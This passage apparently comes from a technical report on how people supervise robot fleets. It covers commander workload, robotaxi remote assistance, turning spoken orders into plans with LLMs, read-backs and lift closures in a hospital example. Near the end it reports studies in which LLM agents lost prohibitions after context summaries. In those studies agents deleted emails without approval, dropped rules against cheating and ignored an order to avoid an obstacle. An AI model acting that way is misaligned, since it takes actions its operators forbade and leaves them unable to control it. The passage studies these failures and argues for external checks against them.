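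This advantage disappeared whenever the commanders had to choose vehicles one by one. Early on, the dispatcher mixed real and simulated drones when assigning tasks, so one commander had to pick out the simulated ones by hand. The commander knew that a mistake could endanger people in the launch area and reported feeling "red lined". A commander also said that without automatic allocation they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for higher-level tasks.

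Software estimated each commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, which amounts to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours, spread over eight of the twelve shifts. Adams and colleagues report this share as 3.2 percent, though it works out to 3.1. They also write in their abstract that the estimates crossed the overload threshold "frequently". Both can be true, because the percentage measures time spent in overload, while "frequently" refers to the number of crossings. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams explains that the overload lasted only a few minutes at a time.

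As with the hospital queue, the average does not show the bad periods. In the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, 16.2 percent of the estimates showed overload. The commander was clearing blocked vehicles without giving them the usual time to free themselves.

The number of vehicles explains little of the overload, though. The longest unbroken overload lasted four and a quarter minutes, while the commander struggled with a failing network and a restart involving just 30 simulated vehicles. The shift with the highest share of overload, 9.5 percent, had only 26 vehicles, all simulated. Malfunctions and awkward tasks could evidently tax a commander more than a large swarm that was working properly.

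The 3 percent figure also has weaknesses. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. Watching a swarm is largely visual work, and a constant average misses the peaks in that work. Both commanders had worked on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. Other team members changed batteries, watched for danger and looked after the vehicles, much as porters do for the hospital's robots.

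The exercise supports the claim that one trained person can direct more than 100 vehicles through grouped orders, but not that one person can rescue 100 vehicles individually. The dispatcher could often replace one drone with another, whereas Robot 7 was the only robot carrying those antibiotics. A hospital commander could use a grouped order to keep all linen robots out of one lift until morning, but a robot stuck behind a bed would still need individual help.

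### Remote helpers for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have to staff this kind of work every day. In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about the people who assist their driverless vehicles remotely. Senator Markey's office (2026) argues that remote assistance needs much stricter safeguards when a vehicle has nobody behind the wheel than when it has a human backup.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. As of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 vehicles, but it isn't a fan-out of 43, because the agents do not continuously watch any vehicle. When a car sends a question, an available agent answers, usually within seconds, and then returns to a shared pool. The 3,000 also includes any cars that are parked or charging.

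The same statement gives a figure of more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. If every ride produced one question, an agent would have about a minute and three quarters to answer it. The actual load is unknown because none of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), so nobody outside the companies can calculate a neglect time or judge whether 70 agents are enough.

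The letters from other companies are less specific. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no ratio of staff to vehicles, though the senator had asked about it. May Mobility wrote only that it employs "a relatively small number" of agents and treated its internal policies as confidential. Tesla's staff work through a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when software assigns it to them. Tesla did not say how many cars each person covers.

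### When many robots need help at once

A shared pool of operators works well as long as vehicles run into trouble independently, because only a few usually need help at once. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars needed the same guidance at the same time. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

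Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's own explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a sharp rise in requests created a backlog. Some answers came so late that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo did not say how many requests there were or how long the cars waited.

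Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it was starting out, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Each check was a gate, in the sense used earlier. A gate causes little trouble when a few cars reach it at different times, but during the power cut many cars reached one at once. Stopping may be safe for a single car, but dozens of stopped cars can block streets that emergency vehicles need.

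The hospital's queueing calculation has the same limitation, because it assumes that robots stop independently. For a fleet of eight, it predicts that all eight will be stopped at once for about eight seconds in an eight-hour shift. A fire door closing across the basement corridor could stop them all within minutes. If the commander then spent 2 minutes on each robot, the last one would wait 14 minutes for help to begin, and the average wait would be 7 minutes instead of 2.5.

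More staff would shorten such a queue, but Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions. It began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The hospital could let the fleet manager mark the corridor as closed, so that robots still on their way would take another route without asking. The commander could give one order to all the robots already at the door.

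One order to all eight robots could just move the queue to the lifts. If each of the two lifts takes one robot at a time, the last two robots have to wait while each lift makes three trips. The commander would do better to hold the robots out of the way and release them a few at a time, starting with any that carry something urgent. Waymo did much the same on the night of the power cut when it paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to the depots in waves.

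## From spoken words to a changed plan

A commander who wants to hold eight robots back from the lifts has to give that order to the fleet manager. On most screens this means selecting robots and choosing from menus. The commander can also speak the order, and LLMs now let people use ordinary sentences instead of memorised commands. Software still has to turn the speech into a precise order, and a mistake in that step can send the wrong robot or close the wrong lift.

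Suppose the commander of the example hospital says, "Robot 7, take the blood samples to the lab first, and keep lift B free until the transfer is done." It takes eight steps to get from this sentence to a robot following a new route.

| Step | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the microphone | A button press or the start of speech | A recording | The recording stops too early |
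| Speech recognition | The recording | Text | "Seven" becomes "eleven" |
| Structuring | Text | A job, a priority and a rule for lift B | "First" applies to the wrong jobs |
| Matching names | "Robot 7", "the lab", "lift B" | Entries in the fleet manager | The wrong one of two laboratories |
| Checking feasibility | The order and the state of the fleet | A pass, or a reason for refusal | Two parts pass separately but conflict |
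| Read-back | The checked order | A yes, a no or a correction | The commander overlooks a mistake |
| Sending | The confirmed order | Messages to robots | A robot can't accept a new order yet |
| Confirming the change | Messages from robots | An updated screen | The screen shows "done" when the order has only gone out |

### Recording and recognising the order

The software has to detect where an order begins and ends, which it can do automatically from the start of speech and the silence afterwards. Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues (2026) used this method in a laboratory in *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They also mounted a phone on the robot's head to show whether the robot was listening or processing, so that people didn't speak while it wasn't listening.

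Automatic detection can mistake a pause for the end of an order. If the commander stops after "first" to glance at the map, the software may end the recording there. The recorded part is a complete order, so nothing looks wrong later, and lift B stays open to every robot. A button that the commander holds down while speaking avoids this. It also keeps the microphone off during phone calls, when the commander may well mention robots and lifts.

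The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words spoken

The example order has 20 words, so a single mistake gives an error rate of 5 percent, whichever word it affects. Losing a "the" does no harm. Turning "seven" into "eleven" sends the order to another robot, and the software can't detect the mistake by checking its list, because the hospital has 12 robots. If "B free" comes out as "three", the software can detect the mistake this way, because the hospital has no lift three.

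Speech recognition software with a low word error rate can still transcribe many orders incorrectly. If it gets each word right 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets every word of a 20-word order right in 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent, of cases, so nearly one order in five contains a mistake.

Pericu, Rollo and Kashiri write in *A Scalable Robot-Agnostic Voice Control Framework for Multi-Robot Systems* that background noise, dialect, ambiguous phrases and distance from the microphone make speech control harder. Their software adjusts to the surrounding noise before it processes speech, and the speaker uses a Bluetooth microphone. However, they don't report a word error rate for industrial noise or for different accents. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiment in a quiet, isolated room, so we can learn little from it about speech control on a loading dock.

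A site would therefore have to test speech recognition with its own staff, microphones and background noise. The most useful measure is the number of orders in which the software gets the robot, the place or the sequence wrong, rather than the number of wrong words. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 200 test orders produce no such error, the true rate could still be about 1.5 percent, by the usual rule of dividing three by the number of trials. It also makes sense to count errors separately for each speaker, because a good average can hide one porter whom the software constantly misunderstands.

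The choice of microphone probably matters a great deal. In open air, halving the distance between the microphone and the speaker's mouth raises the speech level by about six decibels while the background noise stays the same, so a headset has a large advantage over a desk microphone. Noise is less of a problem for a commander in a control room than for a porter speaking to the system beside a running lift motor.

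### Fixed commands and ordinary sentences

The simplest way to turn text into an order is to accept only a few patterns. In Pericu and colleagues' system, a command consists of a robot's name, an action and sometimes a detail, as in "Bob rotate left". The software looks up each part in a list. If the robot is offline or can't perform the action, the software logs an error and does nothing else.

Pericu and colleagues tried this with two robots, a four-legged one called Max and a wheeled one called Bob. The software carried out the valid commands and refused to make Bob stand up. The delay between voice and movement stayed well under two seconds. The software also refused a deliberate order to "Rob", because no robot of that name was active. Had there been a Rob, one misheard consonant would have been enough to move the wrong machine, so a site that uses spoken commands should choose names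 that sound nothing like each other. (One row of the published results gives Bob's channel as the destination for an order to Max. This is presumably a misprint, since Pericu and colleagues report that every command reached the right robot.)

This vocabulary can't express the hospital's order. "Robot 7 go to lab" would work, but the vocabulary has no command for changing a priority or reserving a lift. The designers could add both, but the commander would then have more phrases to remember.

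An LLM can use the commander's whole sentence to fill in a form. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, October 2025) describes such a system. It works from text, so spoken commands would need speech recognition first. The LLM first determines whether the person wants to add a task, report an obstacle or change a task's priority. Each type of request requires certain details, such as a location, a label and a delivery point for a new task. The LLM asks for any that are missing. Once the form is complete, the person sees the interpretation and can correct it before the planner changes anything.

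Li and colleagues tested the LLM's first interpretation on 90 instructions, 30 of each type, some clear and some deliberately vague. The LLM identified the type correctly in 83 cases, or 92 percent. It recognised all 30 obstacle reports but got six of the 30 new tasks wrong, mostly by classifying them as obstacle reports. One of these was "There is a new situation near (7, 15) that needs attention", which a person might also have misunderstood. Li and colleagues attribute all seven errors to vague wording and rely on the dialogue to correct them. They scored only the type of request, so an interpretation with the right type but the wrong room would have counted as correct.

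The LLM took about two to four seconds to interpret an instruction. Replanning took another one to three seconds for a new task, but hundredths of a second or less for an obstacle or a changed priority. Eight people who tried the system with their own instructions spent longer composing them than the software took to respond. Li and colleagues also ran the system on four small real robots and added one obstacle and one task during a run. The robots switched to the new plan without stopping work.

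Fixed commands usually fail obviously, because the software rejects anything that isn't in its lists. An LLM is more likely to produce an order that is wrong but plausible. The hospital could reasonably use both, keeping fixed phrases for short, frequent commands such as "Robot 7, wait" and using an LLM for everything longer. (A spoken "wait" is no substitute for an emergency stop.) It is hard to say how much accuracy the hospital would lose in exchange for the LLM's flexibility. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of LLMs in human-robot interaction and found the research largely exploratory, with set-ups and measures so varied that the error rates can't be compared directly.

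### What Robot 7's order leaves open

Even if speech recognition gets all 20 words right, the software still has to match them to things in the building. "Robot 7" is easy. The lift marked "Lift B" on its door may be listed as "Lift 2" in the fleet manager, so somebody has to enter both names beforehand. "The lab" could mean pathology or microbiology, and "the blood samples" might be waiting on a ward or already be in Robot 7's drawer.

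Li and colleagues give "get that robot over there to handle it" as an example of an instruction their LLM can't resolve. The LLM has no live information about the robots, so it has to ask which robot and which place the commander means. A hospital could avoid some of these questions by giving the software access to the robots' positions and to whatever the commander has just selected on the screen.

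"First" has at least two meanings. The commander may want Robot 7 to deliver the samples before doing its other jobs, or may want the samples to go ahead of every other robot's load, which would also change the queue at the lifts. If Robot 7 has no other jobs and no other robot needs a lift, both meanings lead to the same plan and the commander doesn't need to clarify.

"The transfer" is ambiguous, and misinterpreting it could leave a patient waiting in a corridor. It could mean the delivery of the blood samples, in which case the commander is reserving lift B for Robot 7. But hospital staff also use "transfer" for moving a patient between wards. If the commander means a patient in a bed, Robot 7 has to stay out of lift B and use lift A.

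A system that asks only about missing details would miss this. The order includes how long to keep the lift free, so the LLM can fill in that field, perhaps with the wrong transfer. To detect the problem, the software would have to search the hospital's records for anything that "the transfer" might refer to. If it found both a patient move and a sample delivery, it could ask, "Is lift B for the patient leaving Ward 4, or for the samples?" The answer would settle both the meaning of "transfer" and Robot 7's choice of lift. The word "done" also leaves unclear how long the order stays in force.

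### Checking whether the robots can do it

Before the commander confirms anything, the software should check that the order is possible. Many of these checks are simple, such as whether Robot 7 is online, has enough charge and can carry samples, and whether the lab is open and lift A works. The fleet manager already has most of this information.

Orders that involve timing or forbidden areas are harder to check. *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, March 2026) presents a filter for such orders. An LLM translates the command into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true and when, such as "reach the lab within ten minutes" or "never enter this corridor". The filter splits the translation into parts. For each part, it calculates every starting position from which the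 robot could succeed, given its speed and the obstacles. If the robot's position is not among them, the filter rejects the order and identifies the part that failed. The LLM then explains the problem to the person in plain language.

In one test, a virtual school bus had to leave at 8:30, reach three stops and return by 9:00. The only way to one of the stops was through a school zone that was closed until 9:00, so the mission was impossible. Choi and colleagues asked three LLMs whether it was feasible. GPT-4o called it feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 called it challenging but potentially feasible. The filter rejected the translations from all three. These models are old by now, and newer ones might well account for the closed road, but a calculation that covers every possible route is better evidence than any LLM's answer.

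The filter has three limitations that matter for Robot 7. First, it checks each part separately, so it can miss a conflict between parts, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose lift A is out of order, and one part requires Robot 7 to reach the lab while another requires the fleet manager to keep lift B free. Each part passes on its own, because lift B works and nothing prevents the fleet manager from keeping it free. But Robot 7 needs lift B to reach the lab, so the two parts can't be carried out together.

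The filter can also be too strict. One of the rules for splitting an order replaces "until" with something simpler:

keep lift B free until the transfer is done → keep lift B free for the whole period, and complete the transfer at some point in it

If the period is 30 minutes and the transfer takes five, the simpler version still bars robots from lift B for the remaining 25. Any plan that meets the simpler version also meets the original order, but the filter may reject some plans that would have worked.

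Finally, a command can be feasible without being what the person wanted. In the school bus test, the bus could visit the stops in any order, but Llama 4's translation required a fixed sequence. A feasibility check would not catch that error. If Robot 11 can reach the lab, the check also would not catch it being sent there when the person asked for Robot 7.

Planning may also be too slow. After the filter approved a 30-second drone flight, a laptop needed 286 seconds to plan it from the original translation and 41 seconds from the split version. A hospital fleet usually has a limited set of routes, which should make planning much faster, but a commander with a robot standing in a corridor won't want to wait even 41 seconds.

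### Reading the order back

Only the commander knows what they meant, so the read-back is the main protection against an order that is clear and feasible but not what they intended. It should state the software's interpretation, not repeat the commander's words. For example, it should name the transfer in "Keep lift B free until the transfer is done, correct?", because otherwise the commander would say yes whichever transfer the software had chosen.

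If the commander meant the patient, a good read-back would be: "Robot 7: collect the blood samples from Ward 4 and take them to the pathology lab by lift A, before its two pharmacy jobs. No robot uses lift B until the patient transfer from Ward 4 is complete. Confirm?" This specifies the ward, the lab, both lifts and what "first" means, which the original sentence did not. If the change makes another urgent delivery late, the read-back should include that too.

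At about 150 words a minute, the commander needs eight seconds to speak the order, and the system would need about 16 seconds to read it back aloud. On-screen text is faster to check, and the screen can highlight whatever the software had to infer. A spoken read-back is still useful for someone who can't look at a screen.

The system should also generate the read-back from the final order, in the form that the fleet manager will receive. In Li and colleagues' system, the LLM first conducts the dialogue and writes a complete instruction in plain English. A second request to the LLM then converts that instruction into data for the planner, so any conversion error occurs after the person has approved the text.

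People don't always welcome confirmation from a robot. In a study published in November 2026, Zhang and colleagues had 32 people work with a robot that fetched and placed objects. For half the groups, the robot confirmed its understanding before acting, and for the others it acted at once. In both conditions, it either interpreted requests correctly or misunderstood them in plausible ways. Each participant stocked shop shelves and prepared a simulated injection for a critically ill patient.

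Participants found the robot easiest to use when it understood correctly and acted without reading the instruction back. When it acted on a misunderstanding, they had to notice and fix the mistake themselves. In the injection task, they valued the read-back despite the extra effort. Zhang and colleagues measured how people experienced the exchange, not how many errors they caught, so the study can't show that read-backs prevent mistakes. It suggests that commanders will tolerate read-backs when a mistake would be serious.

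The hospital could therefore use a gate, which requires the commander's confirmation, for blood samples, medication and anything that closes a lift. For a cart of linen, a switch that gives the commander a few seconds to cancel is enough. With fewer requests to confirm, the commander may also be less likely to confirm out of habit.

### Sending the order and checking the result

After the commander says yes, the fleet manager has to turn one order into several actions. If Robot 7 is idle, it can accept the new job at once. If it is driving, the fleet manager may first have to cancel its current order, as it did when the bed blocked the corridor.

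To keep lift B free, the fleet manager mostly has to avoid calling it for robots. But a robot whose released route already leads into lift B will go there unless the fleet manager also cancels its order. The lift may therefore not be free for another minute or two, so "lift B free once Robot 3 has left" would be more accurate than "lift B free". Visitors and staff can presumably still call the lift, since the fleet manager controls only the robots.

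The new order number in Robot 7's next state message shows that the robot has the order, but not that it has changed course. Better evidence comes when the robot reports passing the first point on the new route. The screen could label the stages "sent", "accepted" and "on the new route".

If Robot 7 can't use the order, it reports a warning. Most warnings of this type aren't worth the commander's attention, but this one is, because the commander has just given the order and will assume it worked.

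### How small errors multiply

If the steps fail independently, the share of orders that come through correctly is the product of each step's success rate. The figures below are illustrative, and only the 92 percent resembles a measured result, which comes from Li and colleagues' test of 90 instructions, some of them deliberately vague.

| Step | Correct at this step | Correct so far |
|---|---|---|
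| The microphone records the whole order | 99% | 99.0% |
| Speech recognition gets the important words right | 97% | 96.0% |
| The LLM structures the order correctly | 92% | 88.3% |
| The software matches the right robot and places | 98% | 86.6% |

The error rate at each step looks small, but by the end more than 13 orders in 100 are wrong. Even the 97 percent for speech recognition is hard to reach. The example order has about ten important words, and the software would have to get each one right 99.7 percent of the time.

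A commander who gave 40 spoken orders in a night would have about five wrong ones among them. If the commander caught nine out of ten of these at the read-back, about one would get through every two nights, compared with nearly three a night if the commander caught only half. Perfect speech recognition without a read-back would still leave about four wrong orders a night, so in this example better attention to the read-back prevents more errors.

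The true share of correct orders is somewhat higher than calculated because real errors are not independent and tend to fall in the same orders. For example, a burst of noise may cut off the recording and also garble the words that remain. Later steps also catch some earlier mistakes, as when the software finds that there is no lift three. The calculation is most useful for deciding which step to improve first. Here that step is structuring, where a clarifying question can help.

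### Plans and programs on request

An LLM can also propose an entire plan instead of filling in a form for one order. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system for this. The rules of a mission are written in temporal logic, for example that robots must rescue the injured before they put out fires. Software derives all the permitted sequences of tasks from these rules. An LLM then suggests detailed steps for each task, an operator checks and chooses among them, and a separate program assigns the steps to robots. The operators in the study used text and drag-and-drop, not speech.

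In simulated accidents at a chemical plant, the system completed 96 percent of tasks, compared with 76 percent for the best competing method. Chen and colleagues also tested the system with one component removed at a time. Without the human check, planning took 2.5 seconds instead of 15.2, but the plans' quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. With the check, planning took about 13 seconds longer and the system completed 70 percent more tasks. This is the clearest measured benefit of human checking in any of these systems, although it concerns whole emergency plans, which contain far more to correct than a single delivery order.

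The checking also kept the operator busy. In one 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, a single operator made 140 inputs, about one every five seconds, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' description of sparse involvement. In their study of 18 volunteers, most of them not specialists, the non-specialists needed 48 seconds to plan with the system's help, instead of 101. The abstract reports a 49 percent reduction in physiological stress, but in the results that figure comes from a workload questionnaire, and stress fell by 11.2 percent. In a trial with real hardware, eight robots completed all eight tasks in ten minutes with three operators, who each stepped in 16 times on average.

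In *Auto-HSI* (September 2026), Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues went further by having an LLM write new control code for a group of robots. The user demonstrates a hand gesture and types or dictates what the robots should do in response. The LLM writes the code for this but never commands the robots directly. From then on, the user steers the robots with gestures alone.

In 270 trials with three LLMs, the code produced the intended behaviour 91.4 percent of the time. Basic movements always worked, but creating a new formation from a less detailed description worked in only 69 percent of trials. The software rejects code that doesn't compile, but code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so users first try it in a simulator. Three operators then used their own sets of gestures to steer 50 simulated robots through several tasks and completed all 18 runs.

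Nazzari and colleagues also changed the code in the middle of a simulated run. The operator stopped the robots and asked for two new gestures, one to stretch the formation in each direction. This took 62 seconds. Both gestures did the same thing, so the operator described the problem, and the LLM fixed it in another 25 seconds by changing one line. The mistake was harmless with simulated robots that were easy to watch from above. A hospital commander doesn't have such a view, and would do better to test a new behaviour, such as releasing robots from a blocked corridor in groups, before the shift starts.

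### Amazon's Proteus

Amazon has the best-known commercial plan for giving transport robots orders in ordinary language. In June 2026, it presented a new version of Proteus, its cart-moving robot. The existing version works only in the dock areas of 25 US sites and moves carts weighing up to nearly 400 kilograms, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). The new one can work wherever a site needs to move goods. Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* reports that commanding the earlier robots required custom software, whereas employees will be able to give the new ones tasks in plain language.

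Amazon was testing the robot in its laboratories at the time of the announcement and planned to deploy it in Europe in the first half of 2027. The announcement mentions "conversational prompts" but doesn't specify whether employees will speak or type them. It also gives no error rates and doesn't describe what happens when the robot misinterprets a prompt.

Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon Robotics, said the robot "figures out the priority, the route, the timing." Fleet software normally handles route and timing, but priority depends on what people need, and the commander set it with the word "first" in the hospital's order. If many employees can ask the same robots for help, somebody also has to decide whose request takes priority. If the software read back the priority it had chosen, the person who gave the order could at least object.

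### Speech, touch and mouse

Speech is not obviously faster than a touchscreen. The commander needs eight seconds to say the example order, the LLM takes another two to four to interpret it, and the commander then has to check the read-back. On a touchscreen, the commander could open Robot 7's job list, drag the samples to the top and close lift B to robots. That might take about as long if the screen has good controls for both, and much longer if closing a lift means searching through menus. Pericu and colleagues did not time their voice commands against a touchscreen, so this comparison is an estimate. A difference of a few seconds matters little, because giving the command is a small part of the time that a robot in trouble takes up.

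Speech is more clearly useful when someone's hands or eyes are busy. A porter pushing a bed can ask for lift B without stopping, and a commander can keep watching the map while speaking. Pericu and colleagues also point out that speech, unlike gestures or touch, doesn't require a person to be near a robot or in its view. However, a commander who is on the phone to a ward can't give a spoken order at the same time, but can still tap the screen.

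Touch works better than speech when there is noise or a range of accents, because neither affects a tap on Robot 7. Taps can also go wrong, especially when several robots are close together on the map, but the commander can see immediately which one is selected. Gestures fall somewhere between speech and touch. Nazzari and colleagues' camera system recognised 94.4 percent of 656 test gestures. Its accuracy was highest for one-handed swipes (99.2 percent) and lowest for shapes drawn with both hands (86.6 percent).

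The commander can combine touch and speech. For example, they could tap Robot 7 and lift B on the map while saying "blood samples to the lab first, keep this free until the patient transfer is done". The taps would show exactly which robot and lift they mean, and the speech would add the condition, which many screens have no button for. Two taps are probably enough for a simple change to one robot, such as sending it to charge. The commander will also need the buttons if the network that carries the speech to the LLM fails.

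## How long an order lasts and whose order wins

At one in the morning, the commander confirms the read-back. The robots are to stay out of lift B until porters have moved the patient from Ward 4, and Robot 7 is to take the blood samples to the lab by lift A. The software has interpreted the order correctly, but the order can still fail later. The fleet manager may make a new plan that leaves it out. If an LLM does the planning, it may give the order less weight as more text accumulates. The order may also stay in force long after the patient has arrived.

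### Storing the order where the planner will find it

A fleet manager replans whenever a job comes in or a robot gets stuck. If it had recorded "keep lift B free" only as a route through lift A for Robot 7, the restriction would disappear with that route. Ten minutes later, Robot 9 might get a job on the third floor and take lift B, because nothing on the planner's map would rule it out.

Open-RMF, free software for coordinating robot fleets, has a better way to record such an order. Its map consists of points joined by "lanes", and a site can close a lane while the robots are running. When a user asked how to take a lift out of service without a restart (cwrx777, in *How to inform RMF that lift or door are not available?*), a developer recommended closing the lanes that enter the lift. According to Open-RMF's *Class LaneClosure*, a page for programmers, the planner does not search beyond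 a closed lane. New plans therefore cannot use lift B, however often the fleet manager replans.

A closure has to register before it takes effect. MrOCW (2024), in */lane_states does not reflect closed_lanes after publishing to /lane_closure_requests*, reported sending a request to close lanes around a robot, but the software's list of closed lanes stayed empty and the robot drove through them. A different command worked. A commander's screen should therefore show "lift B closed" only once the lanes are on that list.

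Robots that plan their own routes need to have the restriction on board. VDA (2026) provides "blocked" zones for this, which overrule every other type of zone. A robot that supports them stays out even if its released route leads into one, but it then needs a new order to continue. The fleet manager can't edit a set of zones that a robot already has, so to close or reopen lift B it has to send a new set and tell the robot to switch to it.

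### A forgotten restriction

The patient arrives at twenty past one and the porters push the bed away, but nobody tells the fleet manager. According to OSRF's *Navigation Graph Strategies*, part of the Open-RMF manual, robots stay off a closed lane until someone marks it as open again. VDA's blocked zones have no field for an end time either. At three o'clock, every robot that changes floors is still queuing for lift A. None of them reports an error, so the commander can see only that the robots are slow that night.

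If lift A now breaks down, the robots can't change floors. The user who had asked about closing lifts found that when all the lifts were closed, a job needing one crashed part of the software. The developer treated this as a bug and wrote a fix. The software is meant to log an error and keep retrying until a route exists, so if someone forgets to reopen a working lift, it could keep retrying all night.

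An expiry time seems the obvious remedy, and VDA's interface has one for permissions. A robot requests entry to a "release" zone from the fleet manager, which can grant it until a set time and extend it later. Once the permission expires, a robot outside the zone may not enter, and one already inside stops, carries on or leaves, depending on how the site has set up the zone. The default is to stop, which would be a poor choice if the zone were a lift.

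When a restriction expires, robots can enter the area again. If lift B were reserved for a patient transfer for only 30 minutes and the patient was late, a linen robot could be in the lift when the bed arrived. It would be safer to show an on-screen prompt after 30 minutes to confirm that the transfer is complete, and to keep the lift closed to robots until someone does. If the hospital records patient transfers electronically, the restriction could also end automatically when the transfer is recorded as complete.

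### When an LLM does the planning

An LLM planner works from its context, the text it receives each time it plans. This may include the robots' positions, earlier plans and everything the commander has asked for. If the order "keep lift B free" appears only in that text, the LLM can still plan a route through lift B.

Prohibitions seem especially likely to lapse as a conversation grows. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models. One model's compliance with a prohibition fell from 73 to 33 percent over a lengthening conversation, while its compliance with a requirement stayed at 100 percent. Another model showed almost no decline.

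An order can also drop out of the text. When the context gets too long, the software usually has an LLM summarise it and continues from the summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) looked at 269 instructions that people had given to AI programming assistants before such a summary. The summaries dropped 6.2 percent of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8 percent of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues point out that an assistant can recover much of the first kind from its own files, while a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. Similarly, in the hospital, Robot 7's destination is on record in the fleet manager, but the reservation of lift B might not be.

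Repeated summaries make the loss worse. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, the first summary left out about one rule, and the thirtieth left out an average of 2.65. The loss also varied greatly by model, with GPT-5.3-Codex leaving out an average of 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an LLM to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted none before its context was summarized. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the instruction. In a wider set of tests, ordinary summaries preserved an average of 17 percent of such instructions, while keeping them in a separate list and adding them back after each summary preserved more than 90 percent.

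But an LLM can have an order in front of it and still not follow it. In the email experiment, repeating the instruction after the summary only reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions from 30 to 13. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, had LLMs control a simulated robot arm and told them not to touch an obstacle. With GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, the arm left the obstacle alone in only 34.4 percent of runs, although the model took note of the obstacle in its reasoning. The older GPT-5.5 managed 43.8 percent. When software outside the LLM checked each route and rejected any that came too close, GPT-6 Astra's figure rose to 91.9 percent. (The added software also helped the LLM plan detours and choose where to grip, so the check can't take all the credit.)

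This is a strong reason for the hospital to close the lanes even if an LLM makes the plans. The LLM could still produce a plan that sends Robot 9 through lift B, but the fleet manager would reject it.

### Constraint, priority and strategy orders

Tran and colleagues, whose system has an LLM assign jobs to simulated robots, try to make orders last by giving them a fixed form. The operator fills in fields for the type of order, the robot or job concerned and how long the order applies. Software rejects an incomplete order before it reaches the LLM. In every planning cycle, the software puts all active orders at the start of the text the LLM receives, ahead of the robots' status and the history. The LLM can read the orders but can't change or delete them.

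| Type | Purpose | Example in the hospital | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | A limit that the planner doesn't know about | "No robots in lift B" | When the operator lifts it, or possibly when a job is complete |
| Priority | Urgency that the planner doesn't know about | "Blood samples first" | When the job, or every job of that type, is complete |
| Strategy | A way of working together | "Release the linen robots two at a time" | After a set number of planning cycles, or at the end of the mission |

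The commander's single sentence about Robot 7 and lift B thus becomes two orders, a priority and a constraint. If orders conflict, constraints come before priorities and priorities before strategies. If lift A fails while Robot 7 is carrying the samples, the constraint still keeps the robot out of lift B, even though the delivery is urgent. If the commander marks the constraint as "soft", the LLM can break it when there is no other way to assign the job. A hard constraint is probably right when the restriction protects a patient in a bed, but it delays the samples needlessly when the restriction is one that everyone has forgotten.

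A newer order replaces an older one of the same type about the same robot or job. If the software applied this rule to lift B, a later order to keep only linen robots out of the lift would replace the order that kept all robots out, and Robot 7 could meet the bed.

The rules for ending a constraint are inconsistent. Tran and colleagues write that constraints last until the operator explicitly cancels them, but their algorithm also removes a constraint once the associated job is complete. If the software had linked the reservation of lift B to Robot 7's delivery, the algorithm would reopen the lift when the samples reached the lab, even if the patient was still on Ward 4. Under the first rule, the lift would stay closed until the commander remembered to reopen it. Neither rule matches "until the transfer is done", because the transfer isn't a robot's job.

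Counting an order's duration in planning cycles makes it hard to predict when the order will end if the fleet manager replans at every event. Twenty cycles might last an hour on a quiet night and five minutes on a busy one.

### Testing the three types of order

Tran and colleagues tested nine LLMs in eight simulated scenarios. They ran each LLM five times with the orders and five times without. In one scenario, an urgent job was in a sealed room that no robot could reach. In another, six robots had to share a corridor only wide enough for one.

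With the orders, the share of completed jobs rose in 18 of the 72 combinations of LLM and scenario, fell in 13 and stayed the same in 40. Tran and colleagues excluded the remaining one because DeepSeek-R1 used up its output limit before assigning any jobs, which would count as a failure in a hospital.

These totals make the system look a little worse than it is. In 42 of the combinations, the LLM had completed every job without the orders, so they couldn't improve the result, and in ten of these they made it worse. In the other 30, the result improved in 18 and got worse in three. Orders therefore seem more useful when the planner is doing poorly than when it is doing well.

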